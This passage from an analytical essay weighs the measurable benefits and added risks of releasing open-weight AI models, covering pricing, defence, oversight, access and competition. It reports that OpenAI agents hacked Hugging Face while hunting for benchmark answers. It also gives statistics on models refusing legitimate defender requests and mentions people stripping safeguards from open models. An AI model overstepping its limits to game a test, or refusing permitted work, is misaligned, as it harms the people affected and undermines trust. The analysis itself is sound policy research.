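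The smaller figure is much closer to the one needed for a release decision, but it covers all open-weight models together. A single release contributes only part of that value, and only until a substitute arrives. The figure also leaves out fine-tuned models, models run privately, and research that builds on published weights.

Closed models might also have cost more without open-weight models, and the smaller figure doesn't account for this. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of closed models with middling GPQA scores dropped suddenly, while the price of similar open-weight models did not. They suspect competition caused the drop, but can't show that the competition came from open-weight models.

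### What changed by July 2026

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 23% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 20 July 2026, down from 62% in January. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, warns against comparing the 23% directly with Nagle and Yue's 80%, which covers every closed model. Some of the remaining 77% ran on closed models from other companies. The four companies' closed models processed nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, but their share fell because total use grew even faster, to 58 trillion tokens a week.

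The shares don't show whether users realised that they were overpaying or open-weight models became good enough only in 2026. In the first case, much of the saving Nagle and Yue described was real but unclaimed. In the second, users in 2025 had good reasons to stay with closed models.

A developer also cannot apply the 2025 price gap to 2026 use, because some leading open-weight models are no longer cheap. Taboga compared list prices with the cost of running each model through the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

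| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

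Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less. One reason is that K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the full set of tests, while the median for other models was 63 million. Grok 4.5, a closed model that performs slightly worse, completed the tests for about a quarter of what K3 cost. A firm that would be satisfied with Grok 4.5 saves nothing from the release of K3's weights.

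### Why users don't switch

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and its customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Nagle and Yue argue that other buyers probably use open-weight models less, which would make their estimate conservative. That follows only if other buyers would gain as much by switching. A bank that pays OpenAI partly for security guarantees and someone to hold liable could switch more of its use to open-weight models, but it would gain less because it would lose those protections. Nagle works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

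Price seems to have only a weak effect on which model users choose, and a stronger one on which company they choose to run it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Because expensive models are often better, this doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper. Demirer and colleagues studied daily price changes by companies hosting the same model. Their preliminary estimate is that a host that cuts its price by 10% gets slightly over 10% more use.

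Users probably have some good reasons for paying more for closed models. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive improvements in closed models don't show up on public benchmarks. If so, some of the open-weight models that Nagle and Yue treated as better were worse at the work people wanted done.

Switching models also takes staff time because, as Taboga notes, firms build their prompts, tests and connections to other software around a particular model. Suppose redoing this work would cost a firm $50,000. At the 2025 prices, a firm that uses a billion tokens a month would save $1,630 a month by switching and recover the cost in 31 months. A firm that uses 50 billion would recover it in less than three weeks. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

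Gateway users can switch models more easily, since on Vercel it takes one line of code. In July 2026, three in five of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. When Claude Fable 5 returned to the gateway that month after a three-week suspension, its use recovered to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Many of the earlier users had apparently found another model that suited them.

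### Consumer surplus and transfers

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and what the buyer actually pays. A firm that would pay $5 for a translation and gets it for $1 has a surplus of $4. When a price falls, existing buyers gain the whole price cut on everything they already bought, and new uses add a smaller gain:

Gain = Q₀ × (P₀ − P₁) + ½ × (Q₁ − Q₀) × (P₀ − P₁)

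P₀ and P₁ are the old and new prices, and Q₀ and Q₁ are the quantities people buy at those prices. The formula halves the gain on new uses because some were almost worth paying for at the old price and others are barely worth it at the new one.

Suppose a firm uses 100 million tokens a month at $1.86 per million, and 140 million when the price falls to $0.23. The monthly gain is $195.60, made up of $163 on the original use and $32.60 on the new use, which is valued at half the price gap. Multiplying all 140 million tokens by the full price gap would give $228.20, about 17% too much. The error is larger when low prices attract more new use. More than half of the tokens that open-weight models processed in Aubakirova and colleagues' data were for roleplay and storytelling, and many of those users might not have paid closed-model prices.

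Nagle and Yue call their result "consumer savings" because it ignores model features other than price and benchmark scores. They cite a survey-based estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT provide $97 billion in consumer surplus. The estimate covers the value of having chatbots at all, most of which would remain if no one had published any weights.

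A buyer's gain can also be a seller's loss. Suppose a million tokens cost $0.50 to produce on the closed model and $0.20 on the open-weight one. These figures are invented, since closed developers don't publish their costs.

| Who is affected by the switch | Gain or loss per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Buyer | +$1.63 |
| Closed developer, which loses its profit margin | −$1.36 |
| Company hosting the open-weight model | +$0.03 |
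| Society | +$0.30 |

Society gains only the $0.30 saved on computing, plus the value of any new uses, and the rest is a transfer from one party to another. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition, since up to 19 companies hosted the same open-weight model while closed developers controlled their own prices. If they are right, most of the $24.8 billion would be a transfer. Taboga similarly argues that open-weight models redistribute profits within the AI industry without eliminating them.

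A government might still welcome a transfer from large AI companies to small firms or public hospitals, but it should report the transfer separately from the gain to society. It should also remember that the lost profits might have paid for research on later models.

### The comparison with open-source software

Open-source software also has no price, and economists have valued it by estimating the cost of replacing it. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion. If every firm that uses the software had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The second figure is about 2,000 times the first only because it assumes that firms would not share the rewritten software.

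Nagle and Yue apply the same idea in their smaller estimate of how much open-weight models already save their users. Here they assume that a firm without open-weight models would buy access to a closed one, which is far more plausible than every firm training its own.

The cost of building a model is a poor measure of its value. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek's own figures of about $5.9 million for R1 and its base model. DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research, and some analysts doubt it. By these figures, Llama 3.1 405B would be worth 29 times as much as R1, yet OpenRouter's users ran over three times as many tokens on DeepSeek's models as on Meta's in the year to November 2025.

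Özcan and colleagues infer possible gains from studies of open source, including a European Commission study that put its value to the EU economy at €65–95 billion a year. But firms can use open-source software for decades, usually at little running cost, whereas a general-purpose open-weight model needs expensive chips and may have a substitute within months. The comparison therefore helps little in valuing a single release.

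### When failures cancel the saving

A cheaper model saves money only if it does the work well enough. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, it costs $0.0186 on a closed model and $0.0023 on an open-weight one, a saving of $0.0163. Assume that the closed model succeeds 90% of the time and the open-weight model 81%, which is nine-tenths as often. If each failure costs F dollars to repair, the expected cost of a task is:

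Closed model: 0.0186 + 0.10 × F

Open-weight model: 0.0023 + 0.19 × F

The two are equal when F is 0.0163 ÷ 0.09, or about $0.18. At $50 an hour, that pays for 13 seconds of someone's time.

| Cost of repairing a failure | 1,000 tasks on the closed model | 1,000 tasks on the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $23.60 | $11.80 |
| $0.18 | $36.60 | $36.50 |
| $1.00 | $118.60 | $192.30 |
| $5.00 | $518.60 | $952.30 |

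The break-even repair cost is the saving per task divided by the difference in success rates, so it depends heavily on both. If the open-weight model succeeded 89% of the time, it would be cheaper as long as a failure cost less than $1.63 to repair. If each task took a million tokens, with success rates of 90% and 81%, the break-even repair cost would be about $18. The example uses only Nagle and Yue's prices for input tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that output tokens typically cost about three times as much as input tokens, so the saving would be larger on tasks that involve a lot of writing.

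Buyers seem to care about failures. In June 2026 Anthropic, whose models are among the most expensive, received at least 72% of spending in every high-stakes use on Vercel's gateway.

The result changes if software can detect failures automatically, for example because code doesn't pass its tests. A user can then try the open-weight model first and send only the failures to the closed one. For 1,000 tasks, the first attempts cost $2.30 and the 190 second attempts cost $3.53, for a total of $5.83, compared with $18.60 for using the closed model for everything. At most 100 tasks would still fail, the same number that fail with the closed model alone. A release therefore saves the most money on work that is easy to check, such as some kinds of programming, and may save nothing on legal advice, where a mistake can go unnoticed for years.

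### What a developer can estimate, and when

Before release, a developer can measure the model's cost per successful task on a few kinds of work and compare it with the cost of using the cheapest adequate closed model and the best earlier open-weight model. Multiplying the saving per task by an assumed number of tasks gives a first estimate of the total saving. The developer should present this estimate as a range because the number of tasks is still a guess.

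Gateway data arrive within days of release, but early figures can be a poor guide to later use. Kimi K3's daily use on Vercel tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, so a forecast based on the first week would have been much too low. Llama 4 Maverick's users mostly left, so a forecast based on its early use would have been too high. A developer needs several months of data to know whether use of its model will grow or fall.

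It also takes time to find out which models users ran before. Suppose a new open-weight model processes 10 trillion tokens a month at $0.23 per million and does each task as well as the model it replaces. Suppose also that the best earlier open-weight model cost $0.30 per million.

| Where the use came from | Tokens a month | Saving per million tokens | Saving a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier open-weight model | 7 trillion | $0.07 | $490,000 |
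| Closed model at $1.86 | 1 trillion | $1.63 | $1,630,000 |
| New use, attracted by the lower price | 2 trillion | $0.035 on average | $70,000 |
| Total | 10 trillion | | $2,190,000 |

If a substitute arrives after three months, the release saves users about $6.6 million. A developer that compared every token with the closed price and counted a full year would report $196 million, about 30 times as much. Three-quarters of the $6.6 million comes from the tenth of use that moved from the closed model, so that share is the most important figure to estimate accurately.

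Public data rarely show whether use of a model is new or replaces use of other models. Vercel concluded that demand for Kimi K3 was new, because use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly. But K3's users could have switched from other companies' models, and Google's share of spending fell in the same month. Gateway operators can see which models each account used before, and a developer could ask them for totals that don't identify customers. The developer would have to survey firms that run the model privately, asking what they used before, what switching cost them and how often they had to fix the model's work.

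## Measuring benefits to security, oversight and access

An open-weight release can help companies defend their networks, let outsiders check a developer's claims, serve people whose languages other models handle badly, and reduce a few large firms' control of the market. Prices reflect little of this, so V and A need other units, such as the hours it takes to repair a flaw or the number of people who can use a model at all.

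### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders is the response to an intrusion at Hugging Face. From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log of these actions and work out which passwords and keys the attacking agents had touched.

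Hugging Face first sent the log to closed models through commercial services. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

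Hugging Face was willing to send the log to outside services, so privacy did not rule out the closed models. The company called keeping the data in-house a second benefit. Structured access could therefore have solved the main problem, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. That access is now part of Hugging Face's baseline, so an open-weight model would add less in its next incident. A company that had not been vetted before an attack would still save the time vetting takes by using an open-weight model. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one.

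Some headlines credited GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack, and a Hugging Face manager told CNBC that the model helped the company contain it very quickly. But ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read two later investigations closely and saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. Recovery also did not depend wholly on the analysis. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not distinguish leftover benchmark code from real malicious software.

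The benefit to measure is therefore the time saved on the investigation. Access to a capable open-weight model may have saved Hugging Face several days. The release of GLM-5.2 in particular probably saved much less, because the company could have tried DeepSeek V4-Pro, which the UK AI Security Institute placed in the same range on cybersecurity tests that month.

### How often safeguards block defenders

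A single case can't show how common such refusals are. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges between language models and student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive answers and advice too general to use as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

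The models most often refused some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests about log analysis, the task that failed at Hugging Face, perhaps because the students' logs contained less attack code than Hugging Face's. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised defenders, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed that statement from the requests, the rate fell to 13.7%.

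A developer who used the difference in refusal rates to estimate how much open weights help defenders would overestimate the benefit. A defender can reword a refused request or try another closed model, and GPT-4o refused only 3.6 percentage points more often than Llama 3.3. The models compared also date from 2024. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request by its potential harm, its value to defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests and how technically complex it is. If closed providers adopted a similar method and it made their refusals more selective, open-weight models would lose part of their advantage.

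### Writing detection rules

Security teams catch intruders by running detection rules over the records their computers produce. To write a rule, an engineer reads a report on a new attack, works out which records would show it, and tests a query that picks them out. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) gave 50 such tasks to 19 open-weight and seven closed models in October 2026. Each task has five stages and a maximum score of 1, and the final rule accounts for 65% of the score. The table shows eight of the models.

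| Model | Weights | Average score | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok-4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.70 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | At least $9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0.66 | $13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 0.65 | At least $3 |

The ranking depends on how many messages each model is allowed. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages, and a model that runs out scores zero on the whole task, including the stages it had already passed. Under that limit, Kimi K3 came first with 0.69, but its score was too close to GPT-5.6 Sol's to separate the two. The scores in the table come from a limit of 300, which no model reached. DeepSeek's V4-flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks under the lower limit, and its score rose from 0.51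 to 0.62 under the higher one, the second-largest gain after GLM-5.3-flash.

The ranking of the top models is uncertain even when they have enough messages. When Garg and colleagues reran GLM-5.3-flash with a 300-message limit from the start, it scored 0.703 and would have come third. They conclude only that the best open-weight models match the best closed ones.

A security team's gain from an open-weight model depends on cost as well as score, so it is better to compare the cheapest models that reach the quality the team needs. If a score of 0.65 is good enough, the cheapest closed model in the table is GPT-5.6 Terra, at $3 or slightly more. GLM-5.3-flash then saves about a dollar on 50 rules, whereas comparing it with Claude Opus 5 would give a saving of $48. If the team needs 0.70, the cheapest closed model is Grok-4.6, and the saving is $26. These are list prices for hosted models, so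 a team running GLM-5.3-flash itself would pay for the machines instead.

The engineer's time matters more than any of these savings. GLM-5.3-flash costs 96 cents less per rule than Claude Opus 5, enough to pay an engineer earning $100 an hour for about 35 seconds of checking.

### From flaws found to flaws repaired

People also use models to find flaws in software, and developers like to report how many. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that such counts mislead because a model's suspicion, a confirmed flaw and an installed repair are different things with different costs. They propose measuring the cost of each repair that a software project accepts:

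Cost per accepted repair = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × s)

G is the cost of generating the suspected flaws, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing repairs, and T the cost of reviewing and releasing them. N is the number of suspected flaws and s is the share that turn out to be real. (V and N have different meanings here from those in the formula for marginal benefit.)

Suppose an open-weight model finds suspected flaws for $0.20 each and 10% are real, while a closed model finds them for $5 each and 20% are real. Checking a suspected flaw takes half an hour, preparing a repair takes four hours and reviewing it takes two. Labor costs $100 an hour. The table shows the cost of 100 repairs.

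| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws needed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Generating them | $200 | $2,500 |
| Checking them | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Preparing repairs | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Reviewing and releasing | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per accepted repair | $1,102 | $875 |

The closed model costs 25 times as much per suspected flaw but about a fifth less per repair. A developer claiming a security benefit should therefore report both the number of its model's findings and the share that people confirmed.

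A measure of cost leaves out speed, which matters because attackers can use a flaw until someone repairs it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides the work into finding a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and distributing the repair. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject, since its business is sharing models, but an evaluator can time each of the four steps. If finding a flaw takes ten days and the other steps take 30, a model that finds it in one day cuts the total from 40 days to 31.

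Finding security flaws faster may not help if nobody has time to repair them. Suppose a project's volunteers can repair 20 flaws a week and already receive 20 reports of real ones. A model that finds 50 more a week would lengthen the list of known flaws without increasing the number repaired. It would help only if it also did some of the checking and repairing, or if volunteers used its findings to repair the most dangerous flaws first.

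The largest gains in Pesoli and colleagues' data came from a closed model. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, offered only to selected organisations, identified 271 bugs for version 150 of the Firefox browser, including 180 high-severity ones. This is evidence of what capable AI can do for defence, but it comes from structured access. Publishing weights would extend access to projects that developers don't select, provided those projects could run the model and handle the bug reports.

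### The same ability on both sides

Both attackers and defenders can use a model that finds software flaws, so a developer that counts this ability as a benefit should also count it as a risk, using the same test and baseline. Epoch AI thinks the most capable models have mainly helped cybersecurity so far, probably because developers restrict access to them. As evidence, it cites the large increase in serious flaws that people have disclosed and repaired. It also expects many more sophisticated attacks if the same abilities become widely available.

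Whether a model helps defenders more than attackers depends on the task. Help with writing detection rules mostly benefits defenders, since attackers have little reason to write them. Help with finding software flaws benefits both, and defenders benefit only after they install the fix. Developers should therefore report results for each task rather than a single "cybersecurity" score, which could hide a gain for attackers behind a gain for defenders.

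Restricting a model doesn't necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik told CNA that rules which hold back legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, agreed that the safeguards create an opening for competitors but thought providers should control who gets which abilities rather than remove the safeguards. Their disagreement depends partly on what attackers can already get. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, a new release adds little to what attackers or defenders can do.

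### Oversight by outsiders

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and having the weights lets them examine its internals. An evaluator can measure the benefit by how many flaws outsiders reported and the developer confirmed, what share of those the developer fixed, and how long the fixes took. For claims about performance, the equivalent measures are the share of published results that others have tested and the share of those that held up. An evaluator needs both shares. If outsiders test ten of a developer's 50 published scores and nine hold up, the second share is 90%, but 40 scores remain untested.

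Many checks don't require weights. Inspect Evals repeated the HealthBench tests without them, and Garg and colleagues found that the answer key for the detection-rule tasks was sometimes wrong. In 16 cases, the key's query found no trace of the attack in records that should have contained it, and in nine of these the graders did find the attack. Outsiders could find these errors because the benchmark was public. Weights helped in a smaller way, by letting anyone repeat the grading later with the same versions of the three grader models, all of which are open-weight.

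When outsiders find a flaw in a model, the benefit comes only once the flaw is fixed, which is harder for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A closed developer can update its service for everyone at once, while people who have downloaded an open-weight model may keep using the old version. The share of use that has moved to the corrected version is therefore a better measure than the number of flaws found. Gateways could report that share for hosted models but not for private copies.

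Modified versions of open-weight models make oversight even harder. A CSET overview that predates NTIA's 2024 report noted that people often evaluate fine-tuned models less rigorously than the originals. But platforms such as Hugging Face let outsiders track many of these versions in one place, so an evaluator could sample the most used ones and record how many have any published safety test.

People disagree about whether openness makes models safer overall. More than 70 companies argued in a July 2026 letter that it helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many of the signatories profit from open models, and Anthropic sells closed ones. Records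 of flaws found and repaired in both kinds of model would be better evidence than either side's opinion.

### Who can use a model they can download

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but far fewer people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into three parts. Resourcing is whether people can afford the hardware and running costs. Technical usability is whether they have the skill, software and permission to use the model. Utility is whether it does something useful for them, for example by working in their language. People need all three to benefit from a model.

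The comparison below uses the models that led Stanford's HELM Lite ranking in early 2025. The hardware column gives only the price of the processors, without servers, electricity or staff.

| Model | Weights | Processors needed to run it | Languages listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | $200,000–$300,000 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | $256,000 | About 70 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | None | 27 |
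| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | None | 13 |

For a school without its own servers, the two closed models were easier to start using than the two open ones. Smaller open-weight models can close part of this gap, such as a version of DeepSeek's R1 mentioned by Solaiman and colleagues that runs on a personal computer. Other companies can also host the large models, so that users need only an internet connection, but those users lose the benefits of running a model themselves.

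Hardware is the easiest part of access to measure before release. A developer can state the cheapest machine that runs its model at an acceptable speed, the machine's price, and how much quality the model loses when compressed to fit.

The price of a hosted model should be compared with its users' incomes. At the early-2025 prices in Solaiman and colleagues' comparison, a million output tokens cost $1.10 on DeepSeek V3 and $15 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 0.55% and 7.5% of a $200 monthly income. Both are well under 1% of a $5,000 monthly income. The same price cut can therefore determine whether a poorer user has any access while making little difference to a richer one.

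A list of the languages a model supports is weak evidence of its utility, because the model may produce text in a language without being good at it. Evaluators should test the same tasks in each language, preferably with questions written by native speakers, and set a minimum score for a language to count as served. The marginal benefit comes only from languages that the new model serves and that no earlier available model served. If an earlier open-weight model served 38 languages and the new one serves those and two more, the release adds two languages, not 40.

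Suppose the two languages have 30 million speakers. If one in five can reach a hosted copy of the model or has a machine that can run it, that leaves 6 million people. If a tenth of those find an app built on the model and learn to use it, N is 600,000. The value per person may also be lower than it seems, since people with a good internet connection are more likely to read a second language that existing models handle well. Surveying the same people about their hardware, skills and languages would remove the need to guess how these overlap.

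Direct data on users in poorer countries is very scarce. Solaiman and colleagues' comparison covers what each model requires and offers, not who uses it. Download counts by country would help a little, but they can differ greatly from the number of users. The most useful data would be how many people in each country use an application built on the model each month, and what they used before. Companies that host models or build applications on them could publish totals without identifying anyone.

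People in countries that closed providers don't serve may gain a lot from published weights, as Dunivin's figures for Chinese researchers suggest. Solaiman and colleagues point out that wider access also extends to attackers, and that some regions with widely spoken languages have few resources for monitoring misuse.

### Competition

Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. It is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and close to zero when many small firms share it.

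Suppose three closed developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A new open-weight model then takes a fifth of each firm's customers, and four companies host it, each with 5% of the market. The index falls to 1,600 + 576 + 256 + 4 × 25 = 2,532. If the evaluator assigns the whole 20% to the model's developer instead of the hosts, the index is 2,832. It makes sense to count hosts when the question is about prices, because customers can switch between them, and developers when the question is who decides how models behave.

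A concentration index also depends on whether market shares are measured in tokens or spending. Anthropic's 12% of tokens on OpenRouter adds 144 to the index, while its half of spending adds about 2,500. Neither version would fall if the new model's customers all came from older open-weight models with the same number of hosts.

Prices are more direct evidence of whether competition is working. An evaluator could compare the prices of closed models that the new release matches with those of closed models that remain clearly better. If only the first group's prices fall soon after the release, competition from the release is a plausible cause. Such a comparison might help explain the price drop that Gundlach and colleagues saw.

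Some large customers can already switch from closed to open-weight models. The online bank Revolut reported that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The figure measures one buyer's savings, not whether closed developers cut prices for everyone else or how much any single release contributed.

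### Benefits that resist measurement

Open weights can spread power in ways that prices don't capture. A newspaper, a court or a small country with its own copy of a capable model can use it without a foreign company's permission. An evaluator can partly measure this benefit by asking how many important services could continue if a given provider withdrew. Many teams on Vercel's gateway apparently coped with Claude Fable 5's suspension by switching to other models, which suggests that published weights are most valuable as a backup where users lack alternatives, such as in a country that several closed providers might leave at once.

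Insurance has value even when nothing goes wrong. If there were a 2% chance each year of losing access, and the loss would cost a government $50 million, a fully effective backup would be worth up to $1 million a year. But nobody knows whether the chance is 2% or 0.02%. Effects on power also build up over many releases and years, so there is rarely a comparable case without them to measure against. People also disagree about how much these effects are worth. CSET concludes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people tend to rely on whichever benefits or risks they already care about most.

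One response is to count these benefits anyway. Leaving them out values them at zero, which is probably wrong, and biases the decision towards gains that have a price, such as cheaper code. A release that helps a few thousand speakers of a neglected language, or keeps a public service independent, could matter more than its measured savings.

Benefits that nobody can measure could be misused to justify any release. CSET quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the benefits of open-source AI platforms for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity "overwhelming". A claim that broad would support publishing almost any model, however dangerous. Unmeasured harms can likewise be misused to justify keeping every model closed.

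Developers can count these benefits without giving them unlimited weight if they measure them against the same baseline as the release's other effects. Before release, a developer should state who would become more independent, what those people could do that they can't do with existing open-weight models, and what evidence a year later would show that this had happened. If those people already have access to an equally good open-weight model, the release disperses little additional power, however valuable dispersed power is in general.

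## Estimating the added risk on the same terms

A developer can estimate the harm a release adds with much the same formula as the benefit:

R = Σⱼ Pⱼ × Lⱼ × Tⱼ

R is the marginal risk, summed over each kind of harm j. P is the number of extra incidents the release would cause each month. For a rare event, P is far below one and can be treated as the added chance of the event in a given month. L is the average loss from one incident. T is the number of months until people who want to cause this harm could get equal help from another model.

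Older industries already state risk in this form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites US aviation guidance that the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit specifies a probability, a kind of loss and a period. AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, for example by adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill. A capability level doesn't specify a loss or a period, so nobody can compare it with staff hours saved.

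### The same baseline, period, population and unit

Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models, and the choice can determine the result. In the hospital example, comparing the new model with no AI would raise the estimated six-month benefit from $114 million to $240 million. If the developer then compared the risk with the best open-weight model already available, it could report almost no added harm. Each figure might be accurate, but because they use different baselines, together they would make the release look much better than it is.

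The risk estimate should also cover the same period as the benefit estimate, although T can differ between users and attackers. For example, a hospital that can't use Chinese models may wait a year for a substitute, while a criminal can use any model on the day it appears. A closed service might replace the release for a company but not for an attacker the provider would block. However, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed services always block attackers, since their safeguards can fail.

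Harm often falls on people who never use the model, so an evaluator who counts benefits worldwide should also count harm worldwide. Hardware limits apply to both misuse and beneficial use. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models are expensive to run and modify. A developer that uses this point to argue that the risk is lower shouldn't also count thousands of small clinics as adopters.

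Using the same unit for risks and benefits is the hardest of the four rules to follow. Analysts can convert a data theft and a saving on software to dollars without much argument. When a release might cause deaths and save programming time, the developer should report the deaths separately, so that readers who reject the dollar value it puts on a life can still use the estimate.

### The six steps, applied to software flaws

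Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method helps an evaluator estimate P for one kind of misuse at a time. The table applies it to attackers who use a model to find software flaws automatically. Kapoor and colleagues gave these answers in early 2024.

| Step | Answer for automated searches for software flaws |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers search for flaws they can use |
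| Describe the risk that exists without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools, and need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them |
| Describe existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models; closed models are easier to monitor, but their providers struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
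| Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't greatly favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. For sexual images made of real people without their consent, they concluded that it was high, because open models had already produced vast numbers of these images and defences were weak.

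The answers for software flaws need updating. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. This shows that attackers could do the same, though not that any have. It still weakens the 2024 answer to the fourth step, and it suggests a defence for the fifth, which is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. To estimate how much risk GLM-5.3 added, an evaluator would also need to know whether earlier open-weight models could do the same work at a similar price.

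The six steps don't produce a number by themselves, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to get one. Evaluators first estimate what the risk would be without language models, using the frequency of similar events, case studies and expert judgment. They then estimate how much the models change it. Experts may approve plausible figures without much thought. Evaluators can test for this by planting a few false estimates among those they ask an expert to review. The paper describes doing this with one cybersecurity expert.

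Kapoor and colleagues also used their steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. All seven at least partly identified a threat. Four, on targeted email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence that open models added to the existing risk. Four also left out their uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies were not enough to show an increased risk, not that they were wrong. A developer in 2024 would have found little in them to use as P.

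The method has a gap of its own, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### What others could turn the model into

A closed provider can test the system it sells, with its filters and monitoring in place, but an open-weight developer has to consider every version other people might make, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model and remove the filters. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

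A safety test covers only the version that the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passes can be used to make others that would fail, and that no one is required to test these before people use them.

Most attackers couldn't modify a large model themselves, but Tse and colleagues note that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. How often the original model refuses harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to P. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss took this approach.

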